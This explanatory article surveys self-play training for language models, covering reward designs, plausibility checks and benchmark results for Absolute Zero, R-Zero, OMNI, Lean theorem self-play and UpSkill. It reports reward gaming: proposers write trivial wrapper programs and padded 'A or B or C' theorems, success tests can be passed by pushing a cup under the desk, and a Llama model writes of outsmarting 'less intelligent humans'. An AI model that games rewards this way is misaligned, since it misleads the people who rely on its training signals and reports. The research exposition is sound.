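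These checks are the method's test of plausibility. Any deduction or abduction puzzle that passes them has at least one answer, because Python has already produced the output from the input. Induction puzzles can still be ambiguous. If the inputs 1 and 2 give 2 and 5, the program could be n² + 1 or 3n − 1, and nothing checks whether the proposer's message makes clear which one is meant.

### A reward for hard but solvable puzzles

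To decide how desirable a puzzle is, the solver attempts it eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

| Successes out of 8 | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

A proposal that fails the checks receives −1.

Zhao and colleagues describe this rule as favouring moderate difficulty, although the highest reward goes to a puzzle that the solver gets right only once. The description is fair once chance comes into it. If the solver's true success rate is s, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − s)⁸, so the expected reward is

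1 − s − (1 − s)⁸.

This is about 0.53 when the true rate is one in eight, and it peaks at about 0.65 when the rate is 26%.

Like other rules that select goals of intermediate difficulty, this one doesn't distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a puzzle is to find the last digit of a calculation far too long for the solver to carry out. A guess is right one time in ten, so the proposer earns about 0.47 on average for a puzzle that teaches the solver nothing.

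### What Absolute Zero achieved

The main tests used two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, one general and one specialised in code. These are average scores on three coding and six maths benchmarks:

| Starting model | Training | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| General | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
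| General | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General | Open-Reasoner-Zero, with 57,000 curated problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Much larger models have long surpassed these scores, so the comparison between training methods matters more than the scores themselves. The code model's 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best earlier result for a model of this size trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems. Its large gain in maths is striking because it practised only on code. But when both methods started from the general model, training on curated problems worked better, so the code model's lead depends on starting with a model that is already good at code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

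The proposer's reward mattered less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general model only as a solver and left its proposing unrewarded, it still scored 45.4, keeping 5.6 of the 7 points it had gained from training in both roles. Leaving earlier puzzles out of the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8. Most of the gain seems to have come from a steady supply of varied, valid puzzles.

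Python checks the final answers but not the reasoning behind them. During training, a Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight, even if they no longer need human-written tasks.

### Answer keys by majority vote

Python can't run a question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a proposer write maths questions in words, and used the solver's own answers to mark them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If a share p of the answers match the key, the proposer's reward is

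r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − c/B),

where B is the number of questions in the batch and c is the number in the same cluster of similarly worded questions. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1 before the penalty for repetition, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. In a batch of 128, belonging to a cluster of 32 costs 0.25.

Here, a question is more desirable the less certain the solver is of the answer, with a deduction if the question is repetitive. The plausibility check keeps a question for training only if three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. When fewer than three agree, the question is often ambiguous or its answer key unreliable.

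However, the filter and the reward depend on the same number, so neither can reliably separate a hard question from a bad one. Suppose a question asks how many trips the coffee robot needs to move 12 cups, but doesn't say whether it carries two or three at a time. If half the answers are 6 and half are 4, the question gets the full reward for uncertainty and passes the filter. One of the two answers then becomes the answer key.

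R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to just over 49. With an untrained proposer, the model reached 45.0, so training the proposer added about four points. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the untrained proposer's questions added 3.5 points and training the proposer added only 1.6 more. Without the penalty for repetition, the smaller model's maths average was more than three points lower. Without the filter, its general reasoning average was 26.7, barely above the 26.3 it had before any training.

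The gains did not last. Huang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to estimate how many of the answer keys were correct:

| Round of training | Maths score | Correct answer keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

GPT-4o marked a different, smaller sample from the first three rounds and put the figures at 79%, 69% and 63%. In both samples, the answer keys became less accurate as the questions got harder.

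Wrong keys don't fully explain the decline, though. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when about half its keys were wrong, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 71% were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on a model's own output also reduces variety and amplifies its biases. Using separate models for the two roles also worked better than using one for both. With a single model, only 33% of the keys were correct by the third round, and the maths score peaked after the first.

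### When proposer and solver share mistakes

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's uncertainty reward and repetition penalty, and adds a diagnosis to guide the proposer. The uncertainty reward is still highest when half of the solver's answers agree, so an ambiguous question can receive it in full.

The reward can also rise because the proposer and solver come to share mistakes. *False Frontiers* (2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching for information. The proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and the solver trains on the pair. If the answer is wrong, the solver can learn the mistake. It will then agree with the proposer on later questions about the same document, which raises the reward. In the experiments, agreement on wrong answers rose along with the reward.

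Asking the same model to answer several more times, with and without the document, removed only part of the false agreement. A method called CrossFit worked better. It bases the proposer's reward on solvers that have not trained on questions from the same document. With identical search budgets, CrossFit scored 48.8% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 51.2% with a 9-billion-parameter one, each more than eight points above the original setup. The original setup had done no better than Search-R1, an existing method for training search agents.

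For tasks whose answers no program can check, *J-Zero* (2026) trains a third model, a judge, alongside the proposer and solver. The judge may still approve answers that reflect a misconception all three models started with.

### Asking a model what is interesting

None of these rewards measures whether a task is worth learning. Once the coffee robot can put a cup on the desk, it can learn to put the cup on the left side, then the right side, then two centimetres from the edge. Each task is new and shows learning progress, but most people would find the series dull. OMNI, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to identify which of the remaining tasks would be interesting to learn next.

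OMNI's desirability term therefore combines the model's judgement of interestingness with learning progress. Learning progress is also a rough plausibility check, because an agent makes no progress on an impossible task. In simulated worlds with many trivial variations and many tasks the agent could not do, the combination worked better than learning progress alone or choosing tasks at random.

OMNI-EPIC, from Faldor and colleagues in 2024, also has language models create the tasks. It works in a loop:

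1. A model reads descriptions of similar earlier tasks, including ones the agent failed to learn, and describes a new one.
2. A model writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the test of success. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again.
3. A model compares the task with its closest predecessors and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. A reinforcement-learning agent trains on the task, and the system records whether it succeeded.

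Here a task passes the plausibility check if its code runs and the agent learns it, but the code may still not match the task's description. For example, if the description is "put the cup on the desk" but the success test checks only the cup's horizontal position, a robot that pushes the cup under the desk will pass.

### Valid problems that teach nothing

Even a perfect checker doesn't stop the proposer from writing useless problems. Zhao and colleagues tried to make puzzles harder by requiring each new program to build on earlier ones. The model often wrote a program that called an earlier one and returned its output unchanged, which made a puzzle that passed every check but was no harder than before.

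Proposers can also settle on one type of problem. *CS224R Final Report*, a student project from a Stanford course, measured this in number puzzles. With a weak bonus for diversity, the proposer ended up choosing a single hard difficulty, and the solver averaged 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for a standard training method. A stronger bonus raised the average to about 51%, the same as generating puzzles evenly across difficulties. When curated puzzles made up half of each batch, the average rose to 58.3%, which was still no clear advantage over the standard method.

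The most detailed evidence comes from formal mathematics. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove a fixed set of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but easier one. The proposer's reward was zero if the solver never proved the new theorem or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch for the solver. Otherwise the reward was 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on that theorem. A third copy of the model, the guide, then multiplied this reward by a score for relevance and clarity.

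Without the guide, the proposer learned to write long theorems with conclusions of the form "A or B or C". These rose to more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. Such a theorem is true if any one part is true, so a proposer can make it look difficult without adding much mathematics. The solver proved more of these practice theorems than it did with the guide, but fewer of the target theorems.

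With the guide, practice theorems stayed close to the originals in length and form. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the target theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. Curves fitted to the results suggest that the method would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. The guide's effect on the final result is therefore modest, though its effect on the practice theorems is obvious. The 1.6-point difference is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which Bailey and colleagues treat differences with caution.

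The target theorem, which each new problem had to help with, was more important. When the proposer received neither a target theorem nor the guide's score, it wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer that received targets but was never trained helped somewhat, until the solver had mastered most of the problems the proposer could write.

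Bailey and colleagues refined the guide's standard for a good theorem by hand. They read the proposer's output during a long trial run, noted its faults and changed the guide's instructions to penalise them. The guide stayed fixed during training, and they expect that harder theorems will need a guide that learns.

### What a checker removes

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a common pattern in these systems, in which rapid early gains give way to collapse as the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites a study that traces survival to two things: control over what enters the training data, and a reward tied to something outside the model. According to that study, collapse is the default when either is missing. Python and Lean supply much of both,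 but not all:

| Fault in the task | With Python or Lean | With agreement among the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Removed | Remains, and becomes more common as questions get harder |
| No solution | Removed for deduction and abduction puzzles; in Lean, a false theorem earns nothing but looks like one that is too hard | Remains |
| Ambiguous question | Removed in Lean; remains in induction puzzles | Remains, and can earn the full reward |
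| Formal version differs from what the author meant | Remains | Does not arise |
| Hard but pointless | Remains | Remains |
| Too little variety | Remains | Remains |

Formal versions of problems often fail to match the intended meaning, even when people wrote the original questions. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean, mostly from human-written maths questions. They removed about a third of these because another language model judged that translation errors made them impossible to prove.

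### One model with several ways to answer

Like the proposer, the solver can lose variety. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a common type of learning rule, it soon gave almost the same answer to a problem every time. Its success rate on most problems was then 0 or 1, so the proposer received no reward and stopped learning.

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, address this loss of variety with the objective that DIAYN uses to make a robot's skills distinct. They put a strategy number z in front of each question x and reward the model for answers that depend on the number. A language model can calculate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) under every strategy, so UpSkill needs no discriminator and computes its reward directly:

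r = Σₜ log₂ [p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens) / average of p(yₜ | x, z′, earlier tokens) over all z′].

Suppose there are four strategies, and the next token has a probability of 0.8 under the current one and 0.2 under each of the others. Its average probability across the four is 0.35, so its reward is log₂(0.8 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Training adds this reward to the usual one for a correct answer, so an answer's desirability is its correctness plus its distinctness. Training also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The tasks don't need a plausibility test, because they come from an existing set of problems and a program checks the answers.

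The paper's description of the diversity reward as an estimate of mutual information is only approximately correct. The average treats all strategies as equally likely at every token, even if the first few words have already revealed the strategy. Later tokens can therefore continue to add reward, and the total can exceed the 2 bits needed to identify one of four strategies.

Variety matters when a model has several attempts and needs only one to succeed. Five independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, but five copies of the same answer have only a 40% chance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, UpSkill raised the success rate over multiple attempts by 3.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without reducing its accuracy on a single attempt. A Llama model also improved, but a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model got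 worse. In a separate arithmetic puzzle, success within five attempts rose by 10%.

Shah and colleagues also proved that the improvement over several attempts has lower and upper bounds that both rise with the mutual information between strategy and answer. The proof assumes that the more a strategy changes the model's answers, the more it changes the chance of getting the problem right. This assumption fails if the model learns to word one solution in eight different ways, which the diversity reward does not prevent. DIAYN's reward has the same weakness.
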